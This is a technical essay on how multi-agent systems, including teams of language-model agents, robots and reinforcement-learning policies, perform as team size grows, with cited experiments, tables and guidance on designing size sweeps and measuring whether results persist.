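They name it after Maximilien Ringelmann, whose 1913 research is the classic source for the finding that people each contribute less in larger groups. The exponent b decides what happens in very large teams:

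- **b = 0.** Correlation is the same at every size, and the effective size can never exceed 1/c.
- **b between 0 and 1.** The effective size keeps growing, roughly as N^b/c, but falls further and further behind N.
- **b of 1 or more.** The effective size grows in proportion to N.

With c = 0.2, the formula gives these effective sizes:

| Agents | b = 0 | b = 0.5 | b = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.5 | 3.1 | 3.5 |
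| 16 | 4.0 | 9.1 | 13.5 |
| 64 | 4.7 | 24.9 | 53.5 |
| 1,024 | 4.98 | 138 | 853 |

The three columns differ little at 4 agents but widely at 64. When b = 0, going from 4 agents to 64 less than doubles the effective size, which cannot exceed 5 however many agents the team has.

Suppose each agent is right 60 per cent of the time. A majority vote is then right in 68 per cent of cases with 5 independent agents and in 95 per cent with 65. A team of 65 with an effective size just under 5 would have an accuracy closer to 68 per cent than to 95 per cent.

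### How well the formula predicts larger teams

Bertalanič and Fortuna ran teams of 1 to 30 copies of a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, on two sets of multiple-choice questions and one set of mathematical word problems. Agents answered alone, then revised twice. Depending on the condition, they saw their teammates' answers, only their own previous answer, or, as a placebo, answers to unrelated questions.

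Further models and mixed teams brought the total to 44 combinations, and the formula accounted for at least 97 per cent of the variation in each. This is limited evidence for the formula, since a curve with two adjustable numbers can fit most smooth declines. In a harder test, Bertalanič and Fortuna fitted b and c to teams of 2, 3 and 5 and predicted the results for teams of 7 to 30. The average error was between 5 and 12 per cent for three model families, compared with 32 to 41 per cent for an ordinary power law. For two of the families, they also report that a simpler version with b fixed at 0 did nearly as well, so b is needed mainly for the mathematical problems.

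The fitted values imply these effective sizes for 30 copies of Qwen2.5-7B:

| Task | No communication | Revising one's own answer | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difficult academic subjects (multiple choice) | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Graduate-level science (multiple choice) | 1.2 | 1.3 | 1.2 |
| Mathematical word problems | 4.7 | 5.8 | 1.8 |

Before exchanging any messages, 30 copies gave little more variety than one copy on the multiple-choice questions. They started with more variety on the mathematical problems, but debate removed most of it.

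These effective sizes measure how varied a team's answers are, not how accurate, so a team whose members are all right also counts as one agent. Debating teams of five had an effective size of 1.02 when they used a stronger model that answered 87 per cent of the difficult academic questions correctly on its own. On the mathematical problems, revision raised accuracy by 18 percentage points and debate by 16, though their effective sizes differ by a factor of three. A designer can therefore use the formula to predict when more copies will bring few new answers, but still has to measure whether the answers get better.

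Mixing three model families raised the ceiling from about 1.2 to 1.9 on the academic questions and from 1.8 to 2.9 on the mathematical ones. The fitted b stayed near zero, so mixed teams still had a ceiling.

### Copies that make the same choice

Similar habits help agents agree in the naming game, but they cause trouble when agents need to do different things. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a software project in which 30 agents were started at the same time and 18 of them gave their working copies of the code the same name. In another experiment, each agent had to build something impressive on its own. More than half chose one of two kinds of program, and those with similar projects ran into similar failures, although they could have talked to one another.

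Such habits do the most damage when agents share a resource. Anthropic asked agents to manage queues of jobs on a system with limited capacity and gave them no other way to coordinate. The agents soon set up programs that requested access 30 times a second. In one run, the system received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117 jobs. Two or three agents doing this might have gone unnoticed. Anthropic expects agents in real use to vary more, because their instructions, histories and models will differ.

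### When a team beats a single agent

*Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2026) compares single agents with teams in 260 configurations. The detailed figures used here come from its preprint, *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*. The configurations combine six benchmarks, up to nine models from three developers, and five designs: a single agent, independent agents whose outputs are simply joined, a team with a coordinator, a team of debating equals, and a hybrid with both a coordinator and direct messages between agents.

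Prompts, tools and the total computing budget were the same for every design. Trials averaged 4,800 tokens of reasoning whether one agent used them or several shared them. These are the results, with gains and losses relative to the single agent's success rate:

| Benchmark | Single agent | Best team design | Worst team design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web research | 32% | +9% | −35% |
| Command-line tasks | 34% | +2% | −19% |
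| Financial analysis | 35% | +81% | +57% |
| Fixing software | 52% | −2% | −15% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 57% | −39% | −70% |
| Office tasks | 63% | +6% | −11% |

Averaged over all benchmarks and team designs, the effect was close to zero (−0.3 per cent).

Financial analysis is easy to divide among agents. One agent can study regulatory news, another company filings and a third the effects on operations, and a coordinator can combine their findings. Making an object in Minecraft is hard to divide. A single agent did it in three steps: it looked up the recipe, moved the materials and crafted the object. In a team with a coordinator, one agent was assigned to research the recipe and another to check the inventory, which every agent could already see. Only the third agent did any necessary work.

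Coordination also took more turns, which left fewer tokens for each one because the budget was fixed at 4,800 tokens per trial. A single agent took about 7 turns per task, with roughly 670 tokens per turn. A team with a coordinator took 28 turns, with roughly 170 tokens each, and a hybrid team took 44, with roughly 110 each.

The most reliable predictor of whether a team would help was a single agent's success rate. Above about 45 per cent, additional agents were unlikely to help. This rule was right for 15 of 16 combinations of model and benchmark in software repair and command-line work. In the table, however, debating teams gained slightly on office tasks, where a single agent succeeded 63 per cent of the time, and most team designs failed to help with command-line tasks, where it succeeded 34 per cent of the time. Kim and colleagues call the threshold a practical selection rule rather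 than a universal principle. They used models from 2025 or earlier. Newer models pass 45 per cent on more tasks, so fewer tasks would benefit from a team if the threshold stays the same.

In the preprint, independent teams "amplified" errors 17.2 times, and teams with a coordinator 4.4 times. These figures estimate the extra work caused by coordination failures in the agents' logs, not the increase in failed tasks. Failed tasks rose by a factor of only about 1.1 to 1.3.

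The study gives better evidence on whether to use a team than on how large to make it, because its main comparisons used at most four agents. A side test on web research used up to nine. In that test, teams of Gemini 2.0 Flash did best with seven agents and worse with more, while debating teams of the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro did best at a smaller size.

### Agents that each see part of a flag

A larger team may also hold more evidence, if its members see different things. Pavlova and Tanaka (2026) tested this in *Flag Game* with a hidden flag from one of 28 countries. Each agent saw a random piece covering a sixteenth of the flag. The program repeatedly picked two agents, and one told the other in one sentence which country it suspected and why. Agents kept their own piece in view and remembered up to eight messages.

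With GPT-4o agents and 40 runs at each size, mean accuracy, the average share of agents that named the right country at the end, was highest with 16 agents. It was roughly level at 32 and lower at 64 and 128, according to a summary for the laboratory behind the work by Shaw, in *Can Adding More AI Agents Reduce Performance?* The way groups failed changed more clearly than their accuracy:

| Agents | Agreed on the right country | Agreed on a wrong country | Split between rival countries |
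|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 50–53% | 26–34% | 13–24% |
| 16 | 50–53% | 0–11% | 18–45% |
| 64 | 37–42% | 0–5% | 34–55% |
| 128 | 38–41% | 0% | 57–60% |

The ranges reflect stricter and looser definitions of agreement and of a split. The remaining runs ended with opinions scattered more widely.

Pavlova and Tanaka explain the change with a simple model. Some pieces of the flag clearly indicate the true country, while others point to a rival, as a piece of the French flag with only white and red may suggest Peru. Agents with either kind of piece mostly stick to their view, and agents with an ambiguous piece copy what they hear. In the model's main example, a piece has a 29 per cent chance of favouring the true country and a 16 per cent chance of favouring the rival. At those rates, 34 per cent of groups of 4 contain stubborn agents on both sides, compared with 93 per cent of groups of 16. Small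 groups can therefore often agree, even on the wrong country, because they lack evidence for one side, whereas large groups nearly always contain two camps that cannot persuade each other.

This explains the shift from false agreement to division well, but the peak in accuracy less well. Accuracy in the model doesn't peak if the evidence shares stay fixed. It peaks, at 32 agents, only when the researchers use the shares they measured for each run. With 40 runs per size, chance could also explain the drop in correct agreement from about 50 to 40 per cent, though not the disappearance of false agreement. The result at 16 agents is therefore not a basis for choosing a team size for other tasks.

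Good evidence also had less influence in larger groups. In a test with the German flag, Pavlova and Tanaka gave an eighth of the agents a piece that clearly identified it. Mean accuracy rose by 40 percentage points with 8 agents but by only about 17 with 128.

### Tasks that depend on one another

Anthropic ran larger teams on two kinds of software work. In the first, 45 agents looked for security flaws in 15 open-source projects, shared a forum and reviewed one another's findings. An agent that missed a flaw did not disrupt the other agents' work. Using the model Claude Mythos Preview, the team found 266 flaws with 27 million tokens, while agents that worked separately found 21 with 6.5 million. About half of the team's flaws were outside the directories that the separate agents were told to search. Within those directories, the two methods found a similar number of flaws per token. Each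 method found flaws that the other missed, and only 12 flaws were common to both.

The second task was to build a fantasy game for web browsers, which required agents to build on one another's code. Teams of 10 to 80 agents worked for 12 hours and submitted their changes to a shared version of the program. As teams grew, a smaller share of changes made it into the shared version, and the drop was steep for two older models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. In teams of 80, these models submitted 876 and 980 changes but completed few of them. The changes often conflicted, and agents then abandoned them.

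Two newer models, Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview, got most of their changes accepted, but mainly because each agent kept to its own files. Only Sonnet 5 had a high acceptance rate while also doing real work on shared files. Giving agents fixed roles or appointing one as chief executive made little difference, so in this test the choice of model mattered more than how the team was organised. None of the teams made a good game, so a high acceptance rate is evidence of smoother cooperation but not of a better product.

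It is unclear how much real work resembles the search for flaws. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* says that most economically relevant tasks can be split into parts that need little shared context. If so, the difficulties with the game would affect a minority of tasks, though these would include large software projects.

### A shared store that limits reading

The best evidence that larger teams can keep improving comes from ScaleMAS, the system that Qi and colleagues built. Its agents have no roles or coordinator and never write to one another directly. They use a shared store of short messages in three ways:

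1. An agent publishes a finding and cites any earlier messages it built on.
2. It searches the store and receives a fixed maximum number of results.
3. It opens particular messages, for example those that a search result cites.

An agent therefore reads the same amount per search whether 4 or 128 agents are writing. Messages that later work has cited rank higher in search results, so useful findings become easier to find without any agent having to judge every message. Messages also remain available if the agent that wrote them fails, and no agent has to wait for a particular other agent.

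Qi and colleagues ran up to 128 agents on two tasks, using the small model Qwen3.5-9B. One task was to find 20 contradictions planted in software manuals. A single agent found 4 per cent of them, 16 agents found 29 per cent and 128 found 51 per cent, and the share rose with each doubling of the number of agents. A debating team and a team that read everything in a common document never exceeded 7 per cent. The other task was to write computer-checked mathematical proofs. The success rate rose from 24 per cent with one agent to 56 per cent with 16, then levelled off just below 60 per cent.

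The contradictions task suits large teams because the 20 answers are separate and false reports carry no penalty. In practice, someone would have to sort the real contradictions from the mistaken ones, and a larger team might produce more of both.

Ranking by citations mattered as much as limiting the agents' reading. Without the ranking, the accuracy of eight agents on web research fell from 60 to 41 per cent, about the same as with search results in random order. A designer who copies only the shared store may therefore benefit much less from it.

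### Learning to share with four agents

Jha, Faria and colleagues (2026), in *s3*, trained agents to work out for themselves how to share information. Each team had four copies of a small model that could send and read messages whenever they liked. In one task, each agent received a private number, and the team succeeded if any member submitted the complete list in order. All agents earned the same reward.

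After training, teams of four succeeded 93 per cent of the time, mostly by having each agent announce its number once. Teams that learned by imitating their own successful attempts reached 35 per cent. When each agent earned a reward only for its own correct list, the success rate was 13 per cent, and many agents read the others' numbers without ever sending their own, which is the free-rider problem of the public goods game.

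The trained strategy also worked in somewhat larger teams without retraining. With eight agents, it succeeded more than 20 times as often as the imitation-trained strategy, and it continued to outperform both alternatives through 12 agents. With 16 agents, all the methods performed poorly.

Part of that failure comes from the task, which needs every agent's number. If each message is sent, read and recorded correctly 95 per cent of the time, a given agent gets the complete list in 86 per cent of runs with 4 agents (0.95³) but only 46 per cent with 16 (0.95¹⁵). With 16 agents, reaching 86 per cent would require 99 per cent reliability per message. ScaleMAS avoids this problem because its agents look for a few useful messages and can miss the rest. Limiting how much agents read would not help a team that has to collect every number.

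Jha and colleagues' second task was to find the exit of a maze, which any agent could do alone. Four communicating agents did nearly as well as six independent ones, and six communicating agents beat six independent ones by about seven percentage points. In the largest teams, independent agents almost always found the exit too, so communication could help only a little. Jha and colleagues used small models and trained each version only once, so the 12-agent and 16-agent results could change with another training run.

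### Comparisons at equal cost

Eight agents with the same allowance as one use up to eight times as much computation, and that alone can raise the score. If a single attempt succeeds 20 per cent of the time, at least one of eight independent attempts succeeds 83 per cent of the time. When it is easy to recognise a correct answer, a team has to beat that figure to show that cooperation helped. The experiments above handle this in different ways:

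| Experiment | What stays equal | Does total computation grow with the team? |
|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | Total budget for a team and a single agent | No, each agent gets less |
| Jha and colleagues | Number of agents and allowance per agent, with or without cooperation | Yes |
| Qi and colleagues | Prompts, tools and the limit on action steps; they also plot scores against tokens used | Yes |
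| Pavlova and Tanaka | Maximum rounds per agent | Yes |
| Anthropic, game project | Running time of 12 hours | Yes |

Experiments that fix the total budget test whether coordination helps more than the individual work it replaces, while experiments that fix the budget per agent test whether cooperating agents do better than the same number working separately. A team can fail the first test and pass the second, so the losses that Kim and colleagues found do not contradict the gains in the maze.

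ScaleMAS did well against rivals with similar amounts of computation. On web research, at about 20 million tokens per question, eight of its agents reached 60 per cent accuracy, while 16 agents that read a common document reached 26 per cent. Qi and colleagues also tested how much of the benefit came from cooperation by giving each of four agents a private store instead of a shared one. Accuracy fell from 55 to 47 per cent, compared with 38 per cent without any store. About half of the improvement therefore came from reading other agents' findings, and the rest from each agent keeping better notes.

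They made that comparison with four agents. Their published tests with 128 agents include the two rival team designs but not a group of 128 independent agents. Independent agents would also find more contradictions as their number grew, so although the improvement from 16 to 128 agents is real, it is still unknown how much of it depends on cooperation.

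## Which numbers of agents to test

Each extra size adds runs to a sweep, so most sweeps include only a few sizes, and a poor choice can hide the most important result. With the illustrative values used earlier (σ = 0.05 and κ = 0.001), Gunther's formula gives an output of 6.5 with 10 units and 6.3 with 100. A tester who ran only those two sizes would conclude that extra units make almost no difference, and would miss the peak of 9 at about 31 units.

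### Why two sizes are too few

In *Q-MARL*, Vo and Lin (2025) trained policies with one number of agents, then tested them with that number and with twice as many. In a food-finding game, a rival method called RGE had the best average score of the four methods with 4 agents (0.95) but the worst with 8 (0.64). Vo and Lin's own method fell only from 0.93 to 0.92.

Testing two numbers of agents was enough to show that the ranking changed, but not whether RGE's score declined steadily or dropped suddenly at 5 agents, or what it would be with 16. Vo and Lin also ran up to 10,000 agents, but only to measure how long training took.

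Testing a third number of agents between the other two can reveal a peak if that number is near the peak. Finding a threshold requires testing more than three numbers, because three results can fit either a steady decline or a sudden drop.

### One agent, two agents and larger groups

Testing one agent alone shows how it behaves without influence from others. Flint and colleagues plot each model's first choice of word at N = 1 next to the results for populations, to show where interaction strengthened or reversed a preference. But some tasks make little sense for one agent. In a hunting game described below, a predator loses points for trying to catch prey alone.

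Pairs are unusual too, as Knight and colleagues found for the prisoner's dilemma. Both sizes take little compute to test, but a trend between them may not continue in larger groups.

Above two agents, it makes sense to multiply the group size by a constant factor, as Willis and colleagues did with groups of 4, 16, 64 and 256. Five equally spaced sizes from 4 to 256 would include none between 4 and 67. A constant factor also shrinks chance differences by the same proportion at each step, since they halve each time the size quadruples.

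Doubling the number of agents at each step from 4 to 256 means testing seven sizes, instead of four with quadrupling. If compute is proportional to the number of agents, one run at each size takes only about 50 per cent more compute with doubling (508 agents in total instead of 340), because the largest run accounts for more than half of the total either way.

Group sizes that are all powers of two are all even, so testing only those sizes would miss any effect of rounding. In Willis and colleagues' collective risk game, at least half the group must contribute, which means 2 players out of 4 but 3 out of 5. Adding one odd size would show whether this rounding matters.

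The sweep should also include the intended deployment size and at least one larger size, because a system can work well at one size and fail at another not much larger. Choe's path-finding policy did well with 16,000 agents but broke down with 20,000. The original studies of two rival methods went up to only 12,000 agents, and a sweep of Choe's policy that ended there would have missed the breakdown.

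Tests that run language models directly usually cover a much narrower range of agent numbers. *Scaling Laws for Strategic Interactions* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues) reports more than 5,000 negotiation games with over 30 models, but none with more than ten agents. Ten agents is five times as many as a pair, and a deployment with 100 agents would be ten times the size of the largest game tested.

### Extra sizes and runs where results change

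If results at 16 and 64 agents differ sharply, the change is located only to within a factor of 4. The best size to add is 32, which is twice 16 and half of 64. Testing it narrows the range to a factor of 2. Testing 23 or 45 next, depending on which side of 32 the change is on, narrows it to a factor of about 1.4.

More runs are also necessary near a threshold, because some succeed and others fail under the same conditions. If a strategy succeeds in a share p of runs, an estimate from r runs has a typical error of

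√(p(1 − p)/r).

Reducing this error to 2 percentage points takes 49 runs if the strategy succeeds 98 per cent of the time, but 625 runs if it succeeds half the time. Giving every size the same number of runs therefore wastes runs on sizes where the outcome is nearly certain and leaves too few for the others.

Runs near a threshold may need more time as well. In Flint and colleagues' naming game, small populations agreed quickly, and very large ones nearly all took about the same time. At intermediate sizes, some runs took much longer than the rest. A tester who based the time limit on small populations would cut those runs off and count them as failures to agree.

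If the strategy is learned, the training also needs to be repeated, because another run might produce a worse policy. Choe trained three policies for each class of map and tested each policy on eight cases per setting.

### When a ratio matters more than the number

Twenty search vehicles may be plenty for a harbour but far too few for a sea. In such cases, performance depends on a ratio between the number of agents and the size of the job. Dimensional analysis, a method from physics, helps find this ratio by combining quantities so that their units cancel.

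Clark, Mudrik and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling and Trade-offs in Multi-agent Autonomous Systems*, applied it to simulated underwater vehicles that search an area with sonar. Each vehicle sweeps its own section and then returns to base. Vehicles are lost at random, along with any data they have not shared with a neighbour. If vehicles communicate, the others can also search the rest of a lost vehicle's section.

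The quantities are:

- **N**, the number of vehicles
- **V**, their speed, in metres per second
- **R**, the range of their sensors, in metres
- **λ**, the rate at which each vehicle is lost, per second
- **A**, the area to search, in square metres

Clark and colleagues found that communicating vehicles cover practically the whole area when

(V R / (λ A)) (N − 1) ≥ 1.

Suppose V = 2 m/s, R = 50 m, λ = 0.0001 per second and A = 10 square kilometres, which is 10,000,000 square metres. Then:

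1. A vehicle travels an average of V/λ = 20,000 metres before it is lost.
2. Multiplying by R gives 1,000,000 square metres. The vehicle actually sweeps twice this area, because its sensors reach 50 metres to each side.
3. Dividing by A gives 0.1, a number without units.

The condition becomes 0.1 × (N − 1) ≥ 1, so the search needs at least 11 vehicles. Doubling the area halves the ratio to 0.05 and raises the minimum to 21. A result such as "11 vehicles are enough" is therefore of little use unless it is reported with the area, speed, sensor range and loss rate.

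Vehicles that cannot communicate need V R N / (λ A) to exceed 10, which means more than 100 vehicles for the original area. They need a ratio about three times as high as communicating vehicles do to cover 20 per cent of the area, and about ten times as high to cover 80 per cent. A change of strategy can therefore change the shape of the curve, so each strategy needs its own sweep.

The ratio also helps in choosing how many agents to test. In the example, 6, 11, 21 and 41 communicating vehicles give ratios of 0.5, 1, 2 and 4, which cover both sides of the expected threshold. A small test can also stand in for a larger one. Six vehicles searching 5 square kilometres give the same ratio as 11 searching 10, so both groups should cover about the same share of their area. If their results differ, the ratio omits a factor that affects coverage.

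One candidate is battery life. Clark and colleagues suggest comparing the area the whole fleet could sweep on full batteries with the area to be searched. With ten-hour batteries, the 11 vehicles could sweep about 79 square kilometres, nearly eight times the search area, so batteries should make little difference. They could matter a great deal if the two areas were nearly equal.

The worked example goes beyond the simulations, which had 4 to 20 vehicles with sensor ranges of 5 to 20 metres. Clark and colleagues also assumed that shared information reaches the whole fleet instantly. They ran each setting 10,000 times, so the curve is precise for their model, but they do not claim that it holds universally.

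### One curve for groups of 11 to 1,001

The same approach can work when agents compete. In the minority game, an odd number of agents repeatedly choose between two groups, and everyone in the smaller group earns a point. Choosing the less crowded of two roads is similar.

Each agent bases its choice on which group won in each of the last m rounds. Either group can win a round, so there are 2^m possible histories, and a strategy is a table that lists a choice for each history. Every agent receives two random tables and uses whichever would have scored better so far.

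Savit, Manuca and Riolo, in *Adaptive Competition, Market Efficiency, Phase Transitions and Spin-Glasses*, ran this game with 11 to 1,001 agents and various values of m. They measured how much the size of a group fluctuates, because large fluctuations mean small minorities and few points. After they divided the variance of the group's size by N, the results for all the different sizes fell on nearly the same curve when plotted against

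2^m / N.

The agents did best when this ratio was near 0.5. With a memory of six rounds, there are 64 possible histories, and the curve implies:

| Agents | 64/N | Points earned |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | 5.8 | Slightly more than with random choices |
| 101 | 0.63 | Close to the most possible in this game |
| 1,001 | 0.06 | Far fewer than with random choices |

Testing only groups of 11 and 1,001 agents would suggest that this way of choosing gets worse as groups grow, and would not show how well it works with 101.

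The large group does badly because too many agents learn the same thing from past results. If group 1 wins after a certain history, then when that history recurs, agents prefer a table that assigns them to group 1, and about 75 per cent of them have at least one. They therefore crowd into group 1, and only a quarter of the agents earn a point. When there are more possible histories per agent, fewer of them make the same choice.

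Savit and colleagues ran 32 games for each memory length with 101 agents. Results varied much more between games when the ratio was below its best value. Extra repetitions are therefore useful in this game throughout the crowded side of the transition, as well as near the transition itself. The largest groups needed 100,000 rounds to give stable results, while the others needed 10,000.

Because m is a whole number, each step in m doubles the ratio, which leaves gaps between the ratios tested in the range where the behaviour changes. *The Structure of Adaptive Competition in Minority Games* introduces a way to interpolate between whole values of m. A tester can also fill the gaps by changing N. With m = 6, for example, 91 agents give a ratio of 0.70 and 127 give 0.50.

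A curve measured for one kind of agent may not fit another. In *Evolution in Minority Games I. Games with a Fixed Strategy Space*, Li, Riolo and Savit let some of the poorest agents replace their tables every 10,000 rounds. The ratio still applied, as results for 101 to 801 agents again fell on one curve, with the best performance at the same memory length. But the agents did much better overall, and even those with short memories now beat random choice, so the old curve would have given the wrong forecast.

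### Separating size from density

A second floor, four times as large as the first, makes it possible to tell the effects of size and density apart:

| | Floor of 100 m² | Floor of 400 m² |
|---|---|---|
| 4 robots | 0.04 per m² | 0.01 per m² |
| 16 robots | 0.16 per m² | 0.04 per m² |

Comparing 4 robots on the small floor with 16 on the large one changes the number of robots while keeping their density the same, and comparing 16 robots on both floors changes only the density. Müller's 18 robots still need to be tested on a floor 4.5 times as large.

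A larger floor can also mean longer journeys, which lower output even if the robots never block each other. Testers can keep each robot's destinations within the same distance as before, or they can report results by distance. *DecArena* (Cheng, Rokhlenko and colleagues, 2026) reports results by distance for networks of language-model agents that can contact only their neighbours. A task may need a tool that belongs to an agent several steps away. Grouping the results by the distance to the farthest tool shows whether a larger network causes problems itself or only makes searches longer.

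Choe varied the number of agents on three random maps. On a 32 × 32 map, the policy still outperformed the other methods shown when 700 agents filled at least 68 per cent of the free space. On a 256 × 256 map, it broke down when 20,000 agents filled 38 per cent of the free space. Density alone therefore cannot explain the breakdown, which is consistent with Choe's hypothesis about long-distance conflicts.

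*A Separation Principle for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Pezzetti, Lanzetti and colleagues, 2026) kept density constant by enlarging the grid in proportion to the number of agents, from 2 to 128. A standard method that trains all agents together failed with 8 agents, even after two billion steps. Density did not rise, so the cause must be something else that grows with the team, such as the number of possible joint actions. The paper's own method, which trains a policy for one agent and assigns the destinations separately, worked with all 128.

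They also took a policy trained with 20 vehicles and used it for fleets of 1 to 100 on a map of southern Manhattan. It cut travel times by 15 to 21 per cent compared with a rule based on shortest paths. The map stayed the same, so density rose with the fleet. But the method assumes that vehicles do not affect one another's movements, so the result is evidence about assigning and routing vehicles, not about the congestion they cause.

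### Training size and test size

A learned strategy can be trained with one number of agents and tested with another. In *Evaluating Generalization and Transfer Capacity of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Guresti and Ure (2021) tested every combination of training and test numbers in two simulated tasks. They trained three policies with each number of agents and tested each policy 300 times with each number.

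In one task, cars had to cross junctions without colliding. These are the average success rates:

| Trained with | Tested with 3 | 5 | 10 | 15 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 cars | 99% | 92% | 56% | 26% | 23% |
| 5 cars | 99% | 97% | 77% | 58% | 58% |
| 10 cars | 100% | 99% | 95% | 84% | 73% |
| 15 cars | 100% | 99% | 94% | 85% | 79% |
| 20 cars | 99% | 99% | 90% | 83% | 79% |

Each row shows how one kind of policy performs as traffic grows, and each column shows which training size is best for a given deployment. The policies are indistinguishable in a test with three cars, but their success rates with 20 cars range from 23 to 79 per cent.

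In Guresti and Ure's experiments, training with 15 cars worked as well as training with 20, even in tests with 20. They describe 15 as better, but the averages were equal in tests with 20 cars, and in tests with 15 they differed by less than the variation between runs. The stronger finding is that the number of cars in training did not have to match the number in deployment, though training with three or five was too few.

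In the other task, where predators had to cooperate to catch prey, policies trained with fewer agents did better. In tests with 20 predators, policies trained with 5 earned an average total of 196 points, compared with 194 for those trained with 20 and 168 for those trained with 80. In tests with 5 predators, policies trained with 80 earned 11 points, compared with 42 for those trained with 5.

The results for large teams need some caution because the grid always had 20 × 20 cells. With 80 predators and 80 prey, the animals would fill 40 per cent of it. Catching prey was then so easy that every policy earned between 9.8 and 10 points per predator. Policies trained with few agents led by about 1 per cent in that test, but this is weak evidence of how well they would do in a large but less crowded area.

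A full grid requires training at every size, but a partial one can still be useful. Cheng and colleagues train agents on networks of 10 and 50 and keep networks of 100, 500 and 1,000 for testing. Another option, from Takahagi and colleagues, is to continue training a copied policy at the new team size. If this improves results a lot, the policy needed to adapt to the new size. They also point out that the result can depend on which agent is copied, so a tester should try more than one.

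### Cheaper ways to reach large sizes

Several substitutes for direct runs can extend a sweep to numbers of agents that are impractical to run directly, but testers need to compare each substitute with direct runs at smaller numbers.

**Extracted policies** replace a model with its measured choice probabilities. Passaro and colleagues used them to simulate networks of 100,000 agents, whereas the earlier naming-game studies of networked language models they knew of used groups of only 16. Agreement with direct runs in a small group is some evidence that the simulation is accurate, but it doesn't rule out errors that matter only in larger groups. An error of half a percentage point in a measured probability might have no noticeable effect with 16 agents but decide the result with 100,000. A useful extra check is to change the probabilities by about their measurement error and see whether the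 same word still wins.

**Strategies written as programs** also let testers simulate large groups with little compute. The simulation is exact if people will use the program itself. If the model will choose each move live instead, the tester should compare its moves with the program's in the same situations. Willis and colleagues checked that programs ran without errors, but deliberately kept those with faulty strategic logic.

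*When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) notes that mean-field calculations take the same amount of computation for any population size. It distinguishes the true limit for large populations from the shortcut of replacing an agent's neighbours with their average. The shortcut is a modelling choice, so adding agents won't necessarily make it more accurate. In both cases, simulations at several finite sizes show how large the population must be for the calculation to be useful.

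**Simplified simulators** replace each agent with a simpler model. In *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling*, Itkin (2026) fits a formula with 2 to 12 adjustable numbers to a few hundred or a few thousand answers from a language model. Itkin estimates that one direct run with 1,000 agents can cost tens of dollars and take tens of hours.

How well such a formula works with many agents depends mainly on what the agents see. If they all respond to the same figure, such as the inflation rate, random differences average out and the error shrinks in proportion to 1/√N. If they respond to their neighbours, or if each gets its own slightly different signal, the error may stop shrinking or even grow. In one of Itkin's tests with separate signals, the error stayed at about 0.018 from 100 to 3,200 agents.

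A comparison at one size cannot show which of these is happening. Direct runs with 8, 32 and 128 agents would show whether the gap between the simple and full versions closes as the number of agents grows. Itkin also recommends checking whether agents that make no real decisions would produce the same result. In one simulated economy, such agents still produced a well-known link between unemployment and output because it followed from the simulation's accounting, so reproducing the link would not have shown that the simplified agents were realistic.

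For robots, the comparison should include a crowded setting, so that it also tests how the simulator handles collisions.

### A test plan with a fixed budget

Suppose a company wants to choose between strategies A and B for 256 AI assistants that share an online service. Each assistant in a run uses one unit, and the company has 60,000 units. The service's capacity grows with the number of assistants, except in one test.

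| Stage | Assistants per run | Runs per strategy | Cost for both strategies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 2, 4, 16, 64 and 256 | 20 at each size | 13,720 |
| 1 | 512 | 10 | 10,240 |
| 2 | 32 | 100 | 6,400 |
| 2 | 16 and 64 | 80 more at each size | 12,800 |
| 3 | 64, with half the capacity | 40 | 5,120 |
| 3 | 256 | 20 more | 10,240 |
| | | **Total** | **58,520** |

Stage 1 gives only rough estimates. With 20 runs, the estimated success rate of a strategy that works half the time is typically off by about 11 percentage points, so only large differences will stand out. The runs with 512 assistants show whether problems start just above the planned number of assistants.

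The sizes in stage 2 depend on those results. The table shows the case where A did better with 16 assistants and B with 64, so the company adds 32 and repeats 16 and 64. If the ranking had changed between 64 and 256 instead, the company would add 128, and the same money would pay for far fewer runs.

Stage 3 tests crowding separately by halving the capacity for 64 assistants. It also doubles the number of runs at the planned size, because the decision matters most there. Runs with 256 or 512 assistants use more than half of the total, and the remaining 1,480 units can be used to replace runs that crash.

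The plan assumes that cost is proportional to the number of assistants. If every assistant reads a message from each of the others, the number of messages read rises from 240 with 16 assistants to 261,632 with 512. The company would then probably have to use a simplified simulator for 512 assistants and spend part of the savings on checking it against direct runs with 16, 32 and 64.

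## How to measure whether a result persists

When a size sweep is finished, "strategy A still works with 64 agents" can mean that A's score has held, that its advantage over a baseline has held, or that it still ranks above its rivals. A baseline is a strategy that serves as the point of comparison, such as the one already in use. In these invented cases, with scores from 0 to 100, some of the three hold while others fail:

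| Case | A and B with 4 agents | A and B with 64 agents | A's score | A's advantage | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80 and 70 | 80 and 90 | Holds | Lost | Reversed |
| 2 | 80 and 70 | 40 and 30 | Halves | Holds | Holds |
| 3 | 80 and 70 | 80 and 79 | Holds | Almost gone | Holds |

Which of them matters depends on the decision. A hospital that needs a score of at least 60 from its delivery robots could not use A in case 2, even though A is still the better strategy. In case 3, A's lead is probably too small to justify a higher price.

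The same runs can also give different impressions in practice. Choe compared the path-finding policy with RHCR, a conventional planner, on 128 small random maps:

| | 8 agents | 64 agents |
|---|---|---|
| Total throughput | 0.61 | 3.79 |
| Throughput per agent | 0.076 | 0.059 |
| Share of RHCR's throughput | 97% | 99% |

Total throughput rose sixfold, throughput per agent fell by 22 per cent, and the policy stayed within about 5 per cent of RHCR at all six agent counts tested.

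### Measures and formulas

Let A(N) and B(N) be the average scores of two strategies with N agents, and let N₀ be the smallest number tested. Suppose a sweep gives these results:

| Agents | 4 | 16 | 64 | 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 76 | 60 | 20 |
| B | 70 | 68 | 66 | 64 |

The main measures of persistence are then:

| Measure | Formula | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Share of score retained | A(N) / A(N₀) | At 256 agents, 25% for A and 91% for B |
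| Share of advantage retained | [A(N) − B(N)] / [A(N₀) − B(N₀)] | 80% at 16 agents, −60% at 64 |
| Slope | b in the best-fitting line a + b·log₂N | −9.8 points per doubling for A, −1 for B |
| Crossover size | The N at which A(N) = B(N) | About 35 |
| Worst result | The lowest score at any size tested | 20 for A, 64 for B |

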